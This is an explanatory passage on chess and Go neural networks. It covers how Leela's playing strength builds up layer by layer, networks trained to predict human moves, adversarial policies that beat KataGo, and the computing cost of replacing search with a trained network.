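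### Playing strength by layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek measured how well the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and passed the result through the usual output, which gives a complete policy at every layer without further training. The 16 policies played a tournament with 400 games for each pair, rated on the scale from the ChessBench tournament.

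| Layer | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

The rating hardly rises between layers 5 and 11. The last three layers then add 1,151 points, which is 60% of the total gain. The jump begins at about the depth where information about the third move reaches the first move's square, though the timing alone doesn't prove that look-ahead causes the jump. The middle layers may also hold useful information in a form that can't be used by the output yet, in which case their low ratings would be misleading.

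The preferred moves do not settle gradually either, and until about layer 12 the ranking of the moves has little in common with the final one. In one puzzle, Black wins by checking with a knight on g3, which a pawn has to capture, and then mating with a rook on h6. The table shows the probability of three possible first moves.

| Layer | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
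| Knight to g3 (correct) | 27% | 19% | 39% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen check on g1 | 23% | 49% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 9% | 28% | 52% | 10% | 0% |

The queen check at layer 9 loses the queen. The top move at layer 12 is the rook move that gives mate after the sacrifice, but it is one turn too early.

### Solutions found and then overridden

Sometimes the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles where this happens, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. Other Leela networks of different sizes also rank the correct move first at a middle layer and then drop it.

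The look-ahead still works in most of these puzzles. Patching the landing square of the third move had a clear effect in 86% of the cases where the researchers could run the test. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the solutions depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 of the puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13. When they cut the link in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square, the correct move lost its lead in 30% of these puzzles. It lost its lead in only 6% when they instead cut the most heavily weighted of the head's other links, and in 44% when they cut the original link along with the matching link in a second head. The share of solutions that depended on look-ahead may be higher, since the information can take other routes,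 but the network may still have reached many solutions mainly by recognition.

A sacrifice appears in 87% of the correct lines that the network dropped. In 68% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safety. They used the hand-written scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish to measure how much each layer's favoured moves would improve the safety of the player's king or reduce the opponent's threats. The late layers put increasing weight on both.

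They then tested the explanation by steering. They calculated which change in the activations would strengthen or weaken such a preference and added it to every square at one layer. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped far less.

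In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the BT4 network gives this move a probability of 29% and gives 36% to a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92%. Switching off the component that detects that pawn had nearly the same effect. They conclude that the network overvalues defence in this position.

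A preference for safe moves is probably useful in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes. The final layer, which does most of the overriding, also adds about 600 points to the network's strength. Steering might therefore improve the network's puzzle solving but weaken its play in games, as training on puzzle solutions did for Chessformer.

### What a few more evaluations add

If the search also preferred the quiet move, losing these solutions would not be a prediction error. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on each overridden puzzle with its original settings. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of cases. On the overridden puzzles, the policy at layer 13 predicts the search better than the final output does, with a cross-entropy (the network's training loss) of 1.72 nats against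 2.22. On the solved puzzles, the final output predicts it better, at 0.52 against 1.03. The overridden positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network was probably applying a habit learned from ordinary positions to some where it fails.

The full engine needs little search to correct the mistake. The table shows how often it plays the correct move in the overridden puzzles when the search takes its move probabilities from the final layer and when it takes them from layer 13.

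| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0% | 54% | 78% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Layer 13 | 44% | 75% | 86% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the network's first choice, which is wrong in all of these puzzles because they were selected that way. Evaluating eight positions is enough to correct more than half of these errors, because the network's value output rises sharply after the correct move. On average, it puts the player's chance of winning at 22% before that move and 76% after it. In 97% of the puzzles, the value is higher after the correct move than after the network's first choice.

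So the network often contains what it needs to reject its own choice, but a single pass evaluates only the current position, not the positions its candidate moves lead to. A search evaluates those positions too, and it scores checkmates exactly from the rules, so it would recognise the queen's mate on h7 the first time it tried the move.

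## Networks that predict human players

Leela's networks learn to predict a player stronger than themselves, so improving their predictions tends to improve their play. This need not hold for networks that predict people, because the people may be stronger or weaker than the network.

### AlphaGo's first policy network

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the 13-layer policy network used in the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015. The network was trained on 28 million positions from games on the KGS server between players of 6 to 9 dan, the server's highest grades. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result was 44.4%.

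A strong human player would probably not predict moves better than a good network does. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) had a 6-dan co-author guess the moves in a random sample of positions. The player was right 52% of the time, plus or minus 6 points, while the team's best network reached 55%.

AlphaGo's network learned from the moves of strong amateurs and predicted them about as well as a strong amateur could, but without search it played much worse than they did. It won 55% of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on KGS, and 8% against Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan. One grade corresponds to about 230 Elo points, so these results put the network somewhere between 2 and 4 dan.

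A small gain in match rate between versions of the network usually came with a large gain in strength. Silver and colleagues played several versions against the one AlphaGo used, which matched 55.4% of human moves on its own. A version that matched 54.6% won 36% of its games, and one that matched 55.9% won 67%. But another, at 55.8%, won only 42%. It averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which raises the match rate, and it lacked the inputs that describe captures and ladders (long chases that end in a capture). It probably matched people in quiet positions and made mistakes in tactical ones, where mistakes matter more.

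Silver and colleagues then improved the network by self-play. A copy of it played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the copy's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost, whether or not people would have played them. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a lead of over 240 Elo points. Some of that lead may come from sharper probabilities, as in the Hex draft, because the copy sampled its moves from its probabilities in these tests.

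The full program nevertheless played better when its search used the original network, which was the weaker player of the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a variety of promising moves, which gives the search more to examine, whereas training by self-play favors a single best move.

### The human-trained network and the self-taught one

The AlphaGo Zero experiments include a cleaner comparison. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of identical design for three days each, one on KGS games and the other only on self-play with search. They tested both, and the larger self-taught network that trained for 40 days, on games between professionals. The last column gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, so lower is better.

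| Network | Moves matched, KGS games | Moves matched, professional games | Error in forecasting the winner, professional games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 3 days | 60.4% | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | – | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | – | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched professionals' moves more often by 5.3 percentage points. Yet the self-taught program had overtaken it within the first 24 hours of training. Both programs searched for 0.4 seconds a move in these games, so the result compares the networks as parts of a search and not as players on their own. The self-taught network's better forecasts of the winner probably account for some of its advantage, since the search relies on them. (A sentence in the paper has the human-trained network forecasting winners better, but the errors in its own table show the opposite.)

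The self-taught network matched professionals' moves 49.0% of the time, but only because both often find the same good move. This figure is a poor measure of how well the network learned, because it was trained to predict its own search, not human players.

Silver and colleagues also compared networks of several designs trained on the same self-play games. Merging the policy and value networks into one made the program slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but about 600 Elo points stronger, partly because a single network runs faster.

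### Which mistakes people make

A network has to find good moves to predict a stronger player, but to predict a weaker one it also has to identify which bad moves tempt people at that level. Suppose a pawn looks free, but taking it loses the queen three moves later. A strong engine gives the capture almost no probability. If 60% of players rated 1100 take the pawn and 15% of players rated 1900 do, even an engine that plays the position perfectly will usually be wrong about the first group, because finding the refutation isn't enough to predict how many people will overlook it.

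Each of the original Maia models predicts players near its own level best. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the models to study how a program's strength relates to its success at matching people's moves. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, points out that most positions in real games occur only once, so nobody can predict these moves by looking them up. Maia Chess, the project's website, describes nine models, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The lowest match rate, 46%, came from using the model of 1900-rated players to predict 1100-rated ones.

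Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in May 2026, covers all levels with one network. It has the same design as the Chessformer network that plays at a high level without search, but it learned from human blitz games. Its input includes both players' ratings. It represents each rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. The table compares Maia-3 with earlier methods on 884,049 positions from Lichess games, leaving out the opening moves and moves made in time trouble.

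| Predictor | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Original Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

Some of the information that helps Maia-3 predict people's moves would be useless for playing well. Apart from a few details such as castling rights and repetitions, the best move in chess depends only on the current position, not on how the players got there or how good they are. But when Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions as well as the current one, its match rate rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. The gain was largest for weak players, probably because their earlier moves reveal something about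 their plans and habits.

Making the network larger improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues explain that weak play is simple but inconsistent, so even a very good predictor's accuracy levels off near 50%. Strong play is more consistent but harder to understand, which leaves more for a better network to learn. On this account, the main limit on predicting weak players is chance in their choices, while the main limit for strong players is the network.

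AlphaGo's first network and Maia-3 have almost the same match rate, 57.0% and 57.1%, but AlphaGo's is for strong amateur Go players and Maia-3's is for a mixture of online chess players. Even a perfect match rate would guarantee only the results of the player predicted, which are poor if that player is a beginner.

### How strong the predictors are

Networks that predict people tend to play worse than the strong players they model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced Allie, tested its models in games against people. A program that adjusts perfectly to its opponent's level would score 50% against everyone. Allie without search was roughly even with players rated below 2100 but scored 11.1% against those above 2400, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a player about 360 points weaker. The original Maia models scored 12.5% against the same group, though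 none of them had learned from players rated 2000 or more.

Telling Allie to play like a strong player therefore did not make it as strong, but adding a search largely did. With a search that adapts to the situation, its rating was off by 49 points on average and by 95 points in the worst group, which corresponds to a score of about 37%. The same search raised the match rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Match rates averaged over all players hide such differences in strength because few test positions come from very strong players and a few better moves can change the result of a game.

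Maddison and colleagues had seen the same difficulty in Go when they changed only the grade of player their network imitated. The network learned from games by players of all grades, with the mover's grade as one of its inputs. They then set this input to different grades and played the network against a fixed opponent. It won 49% of its games with the input set to 1-dan, 60% at 5-dan and 68% at 9-dan. The gain from 1-dan to 9-dan is about 140 Elo points, but those eight grades are worth roughly 1,800 on KGS. The network had learned something about how better players differ from weaker ones, but could reproduce only a small part of the difference in strength.

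A compressed range like this could also come from the lower end, if the network played better than the weak players it was imitating. In Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Maia's developers report that each model plays above the rating of the players it learned from. They compare playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual errors tend to average out. That model's Lichess profile has shown a classical rating of 1582, but classical ratings are not on the same scale as those for faster games, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

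### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly in *Transcendence*. They trained three language-model-style networks on Lichess games, one on players rated below 1000, one on players below 1300 and one on players below 1500. Each network learned to continue the written record of a game without seeing the board, the players' ratings or the rules. The networks are called ChessFormer but are unrelated to Chessformer.

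How well the networks played depended on their temperature, which controls how randomly a network chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves from its predicted probabilities. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At temperatures near zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The network limited to 1500 did not play above that rating.

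Suppose four players of equal strength face a position with one good move, which leaves a 50% chance of winning, and four blunders, each of which leaves 20%. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise always plays the same blunder, a different one for each player. A network trained on all four players' moves, without being told who is playing, gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 15%.

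| Who chooses the move | Chance of the good move | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four players | 40% | 32% |
| The network at temperature 1 | 40% | 32% |
| The network at temperature ½ | 64% | 39% |
| The network near temperature 0 | 100% | 50% |

At a temperature of ½, the network squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the good move goes from 0.4 to 0.16/(0.16 + 4 × 0.0225), or 0.64. Near zero, the network almost always plays its most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players. Each player prefers a different blunder, so the good move wins the vote.

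The network's first choice matches the players' moves only 40% of the time. A better predictor that knew which player was at the board would predict the blunder that player makes most often and be right 60% of the time. But if it played its first choice, it would score 20%, worse than the player. More accurate prediction can therefore make the first choice a worse move.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network that reproduces the average of its players' probabilities cannot beat the best of them without lowering the temperature. Without that change, its average score is the average of their scores, as in the second row of the table. A network can also improve on a single player. If that player usually finds the best move and otherwise errs at random, a network that always plays the player's most probable move will avoid the errors.

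Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. The network still usually missed Stockfish's first choice, which it played on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. Its extra strength seems to come mainly from avoiding bad errors at a few important moments.

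The ratings are less certain. Zhang and colleagues rated their networks in 300 games each against weakened versions of Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against the Maia bots on Lichess. The networks are therefore compared with people only indirectly, through two sets of programs. An error of about a hundred points would not remove the gap for the network limited to 1000, but it could matter for the one limited to 1300.

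Voting can also make the network play worse than the players it predicts. If all four players in the example favoured the same blunder, the network would give it 60% and, near temperature zero, play it every time. It would then score 20%, while each player scored 32%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this problem limits the network trained on players up to 1500, whose mistakes may be less varied and so cancel out less. They found that, in positions that occur often, the moves in its training games varied less than those of weaker players. This is only weak support, because stronger players would also agree more often if they found the best move more often.

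None of this contradicts the copying argument, which puts no upper limit on a predictor's strength. But voting can only select moves that some of the players already make fairly often. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their result is not evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert could not.

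## Go programs beaten by weaker opponents

A player who can reach one kind of position and predict a stronger opponent's replies there might win without being good at the rest of the game. Wang and colleagues trained a program to do this. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, it beats KataGo at superhuman settings but loses to ordinary players.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

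Much like AlphaGo Zero, the attacker learned from the results of its own searches and games. But it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from positions where it was the one to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started with random parameters and needs about 48 times less arithmetic per evaluation than KataGo's. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later versions once it was winning often enough, and finally faced the strongest version using more and more search.

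The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. KataGo won only three of the 250 games it played without search, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

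Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join into a ring. Over a hundred or more moves, the attacker encircles the ring from outside and captures it. In one game they analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

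The attacker searched 600 simulations a move in these matches against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations per move | None | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won by the attacker | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |
| Games played | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Fifty games are too few to distinguish an 82% win rate for its opponent from a 72% one, but search clearly helps KataGo somewhat. It still loses most games even with an impractical amount of search.

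Wang and colleagues also let the public play against the attacker on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the attacker was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict people's replies, so the rank may be a little too low, though Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much. By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, so no single rating can describe its results against both KataGo and people.

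### Guessing KataGo's replies

An ordinary tree search, which uses the program's own network for both sides, would usually reject a trap because it would predict that the opponent finds the saving reply. The attacker's search uses its own network and the usual formula on the attacker's turns, but on KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from that network's policy.

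Suppose the attacker is far behind, and every normal move leaves it a 1% chance of winning. Another move threatens the ring. The attacker wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and loses if KataGo defends. If KataGo's policy gives the defending moves a total probability of 10%, the attacker's search values the threat at about 90%. A search that assumed a good reply would value it at nearly zero.

This guess about KataGo's moves is nearly perfect when KataGo plays without search, because it uses almost the same probabilities as KataGo does. When KataGo searches, it plays much better than the guess predicts.

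To measure how much accurate prediction matters, Wang and colleagues built a slower version of the attacker that predicts each reply by running KataGo's search instead of only its policy. Against KataGo with 8 simulations, the passing attacker won 15% of its games when it predicted replies from the policy alone and 88% when it simulated the search. With 16 simulations, KataGo rarely passed too early, so the attacker won only 8% even when it simulated the search.

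The ring attacker depends less on predicting its opponent's replies accurately. It won 41 of its 50 games against KataGo running a million simulations, while predicting each reply from a single evaluation. In five of its nine losses, it reached a winning position but then let KataGo escape. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and gave the attacker better predictions.

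| Simulations used to predict each reply | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move found, out of 5 positions | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A prediction based on 100 simulations fixed three of the five failures, although KataGo was using 10,000 times as many. In games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, the attacker sometimes delayed a capture because the policy gave little probability to a defence that KataGo's search was about to find. The policy's predictions were wrong at some decisive moments, but they were right often enough for the attacker to win most games.

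### Prediction along a narrow path

The attacker's skill is specific to its opponent. It beat the strongest KataGo network of the time and an earlier, intermediate one, but did badly against a much earlier and weaker network. After studying the games of a less developed attacker, Wang and colleagues suspected that the weak network survived because it tended to make unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to rescue the group under attack.

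This is consistent with the copying argument, which assumes that the predictor is correct in every position its own games reach and that it plays the predicted moves itself. The attacker instead predicts its opponent's replies, in games it steers towards one kind of position, so it could not use those predictions to play as KataGo would from an empty board. The copying argument also implies that a perfect copy of KataGo with 4,096 simulations would win only about 3% of its games against the attacker.

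KataGo's losses to weaker opponents challenge a companion to Vinge's Principle, Arbital's point that a spectator who can't predict a stronger player's moves can still predict that it will win. A spectator who knew only the two players' general strength would confidently bet on KataGo and would usually be wrong.

The attacker is poor evidence that a weak player can predict a strong one unaided, because it could consult KataGo's network. It could not read the network's parameters, but it could run the network on any position. Vinge's Principle excludes machine aid for this reason. The attacker was like a weak player who could ask a weak professional, at every imagined turn, what the professional would do. It could even have played at about that level by copying the network's moves.

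The attacker predicted its opponent's moves by consulting a network without search, which is a far weaker player than the network with search that the attacker beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the attacker's developers, has won the same way without consulting any network during play. After studying the attacker's game records, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each was searching 100,000 simulations a move.

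Pelrine needed to know that the program would complete a ring and would not defend it in time, but he did not need to predict its exact moves. He also had to play well enough elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. His general skill was far below the program's, since even top professionals normally lose to such programs. But he learned the method from an attacker that had trained against KataGo's network, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and following a known method is much easier than finding it.

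The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while still using KataGo's network to guess their replies. Both win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

### Mistakes that the network and its search share

With unlimited search, KataGo would detect every capture in advance. Wang and colleagues tested how much search it needs in practice. They took ten games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 simulations, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search longer from there.

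| Simulations | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move ranked first, out of 10 positions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The test was repeated with five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations. After a billion simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The search fails because it evaluates positions with the same network. Search quickly corrected many of Leela's abandoned sacrifices because the value output was right where the policy was wrong. In the ring positions, KataGo's value output is also wrong and stays wrong for many moves. Averaging a thousand evaluations doesn't remove an error they all share. The search corrects the error only when it reaches positions close to the capture, and the policy directs the search to other moves.

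The number of simulations KataGo needs to find a capture grows quickly with the number of moves leading to it. As a rough calculation, suppose the policy gives each of the attacker's moves leading to the capture a probability of 5%, and each of KataGo's replies that ignore the danger 50%. Simulations roughly follow these probabilities while the moves look equally good, so each pair of moves multiplies the number needed by 40. A capture six moves away takes about 64,000 simulations to reach, and one eight moves away takes about 2.6 million. The attacker seems to have learned to use this. In the games it won when KataGo used 1,600 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring. When KataGo used ten million, the average was 8.4.

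So a network trained to predict a search can learn the search's mistakes as accurately as its good moves. If a network learned to predict KataGo's search in these positions, matching it more often would mean choosing the losing move more often. KataGo's own training did not remove the problem, because its training searches were too short to correct such mistakes and rings are rare in its self-play games.

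### Retrained networks and new attackers

In December 2022, David Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network using search. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000. Its score against the old KataGo, which it had first trained against, fell from 97% to 56%.

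In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
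| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations, according to *Positional adversarial training*, the project's web page. KataGo then trained on positions from the first two attacks, but a new attacker that built larger rings still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 network.

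In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent gain and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer called this a blind spot, only two or three moves deep, in both the policy and the value output. Search therefore corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring mistakes, as expected from the calculation above.

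In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. With a modest search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, but then usually lost to the next one. They used the transformer to test a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the weakness might come from its convolutional layers, which look at a small area at a time and so might judge large groups badly. The transformer has no such layers and plays at about the level of top humans when it uses search, but it had the same weakness.

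Pelrine also learned the newer attacks, though some were hard. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 simulations with one kind of ring. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 simulations on his third attempt.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it once got wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the empty points they enclose and in the groups fighting around them. Training examples can cover most of the combinations but not all, whereas people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

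KataGo's current transformers are stronger than its older networks, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a ring attack, so switching to transformers probably won't remove the weakness by itself. KataGo's transformers have also had years of ring positions to learn from, but it is unclear how well they would play against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

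## What the training cost, and whether search can always be replaced

Even a network that copies its search's blind spots chooses a move with one evaluation, where the search needs hundreds or thousands. Training the network may have taken a lot of compute, though, and sometimes the network could learn the skill only from a program or person that already had it.

### The bill for the teacher's analyses

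Most of the computation in training a network to predict a search goes into running the search. Anthony and colleagues report that their Hex program spent most of its running time using search to generate moves. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Their programs ran the network about 2,000 times to generate games for each pass that adjusted its parameters.

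Suppose the teacher analyses *D* positions at a cost of *L* each, and adjusting the network costs *F* in total. Afterwards the network chooses moves at a cost of *n* each, in place of a search that would cost *S*. The savings cover the outlay after *M* moves, where

*M* = (*D* · *L* + *F*) / (*S* − *n*)

If the teacher analysed each training position as thoroughly as it would during a game, *L* equals *S*. If *F* and *n* are also small, *M* is about equal to *D*, so the network breaks even after playing roughly one move for every position in its training data.

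| Network | Positions analysed | Cost of each analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 2017 | 400,000 | 10,000 simulations | 4 billion simulations |
| ChessBench | 530 million | 1.44 seconds of Stockfish | 8,864 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | about 980 million | 1,600 simulations | about 1.6 trillion simulations |
| Chessformer, 2024 version | about 100 billion | 600 evaluations | about 60 trillion evaluations |

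The Hex network comes out best, because it played about as well as the search it replaced. At 40 moves a game, it would save as many analyses in 10,000 games as the 400,000 used to train it. On Anthony and colleagues' machine, 10,000 simulations of the later search, which used the network, took 0.3 seconds. The plain search ran twice as fast, so all 400,000 analyses, at 10,000 simulations each, would take about 17 hours.

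This leaves out the simulations used to find the positions. Each of the first 100,000 positions came from a separate game in which a search played itself, using 1,000 simulations a move. If those games ran to the end and lasted 60 moves, they used 100,000 × 60 × 1,000, or 6 billion simulations, which is more than the analyses used. Including them would move the break-even point from 400,000 moves to about a million.

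The network makes up for its training computation much sooner inside a search, because the plain search would need between 400,000 and more than 100 million simulations a move to match it. At the lower figure, the network makes up for 10 billion simulations of training in about 25,000 moves, and at the higher figure in about 100.

### When the network is weaker than its teacher

Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish spend 0.05 seconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, a total of 766 million seconds, or 8,864 days for a single copy of Stockfish. If each decision by the network saves 1.5 seconds of Stockfish's time, the network has to make 511 million decisions to save as much time as Stockfish spent. Using the 1.44 seconds that Stockfish actually averaged per position, the figure is 530 million, the number of positions in the dataset. Counting the 0.057 seconds the network takes per move raises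 either figure by about 4%. These figures omit the training itself, which ran on 128 TPUs.

Half a billion decisions would fill about 13 million games. But comparing the network with the 1.5-second search overstates the time it saves, because the network is 412 points weaker. A fairer comparison is with a search as strong as the network, which takes far less than 1.5 seconds.

Stockfish is 636 points stronger than the network when it can divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves. The network's 57 milliseconds are about a twenty-sixth of that time, or 4.7 halvings. If Stockfish lost 135 points with each halving, the two would be equally strong in equal time. Braun's match results imply that an older Stockfish gained about 135 points each time its limit doubled between 50,000 and 200,000 positions a move. On these figures the network saves no computing time, so it never makes up for the time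 spent training it. The estimate is rough, since it combines two rating scales and compares an ordinary processor with a TPU.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, according to 2024 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. At 200 moves a game, it searched 980 million positions. At 0.4 seconds each, these searches would have taken more than 12 years to run one at a time, so about 1,500 must have been running at once. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 100,000 times as much computation as their own training.

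The network would have to play almost a billion moves to save that many searches, and it would play them far worse than the search would. DeepMind trained it for use inside a search, as with the network-guided search in Hex, not to replace one.

How much computation Chessformer took to train depends on whether you count the computation used to generate its data. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest 2024 network on 500 million games from an earlier training run. At about 200 positions a game and 600 evaluations a position, those games had taken about 60 trillion evaluations. The new network trained on eight graphics processors for 3.7 million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 15 billion examples. The older network therefore made about 4,000 evaluations for each example the new one used.

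Training has become much cheaper since 2017. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang credits KataGo with cutting the computation needed for a strong Go program by a factor of 40, and says a few thousand dollars of rented hardware can now do what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. Braun's chess program used about 100 billion simulations in training, as many as it would use to play a million moves at its strongest setting of 100,000 simulations a move.

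### Who had the skill first

ChessBench's 8,864 days also exclude the time it took to make Stockfish. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish evaluates positions with a small network that learned from an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb about chess. A network trained to predict Stockfish makes this existing skill faster to use, but they point out that their method needs a strong oracle from the start and is unlikely to do much better than the oracle.

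AlphaGo Zero had no stronger player to learn from, so it had to generate its own training targets by searching. The billion searches went toward discovering good moves as well as learning to predict them. A person who wants to learn a stronger player's skill with little training is in ChessBench's situation, where the stronger player is already available to answer questions. Ruoss and colleagues collected 530 million answers, which suggests that even then the learner can need a lot of data.

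Braun tried to make search more efficient by searching easy positions less, using an extra network output to estimate how much search each position needed. With about the same total computation, the targets came closer to those of a deep search, but the networks trained on them were some 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those trained with equal search on every position. More than a third of the positions had received only about 36% of the normal search on average. Braun suggests that such short searches mostly repeat what the network already predicts, and so teach it little.

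### Trading training for search

Jones measured how far extra training can replace search at play time. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the computation therefore adds about 150 points, which means a score of about 70% against a network trained with half as much, a figure Jones rounds to two thirds.

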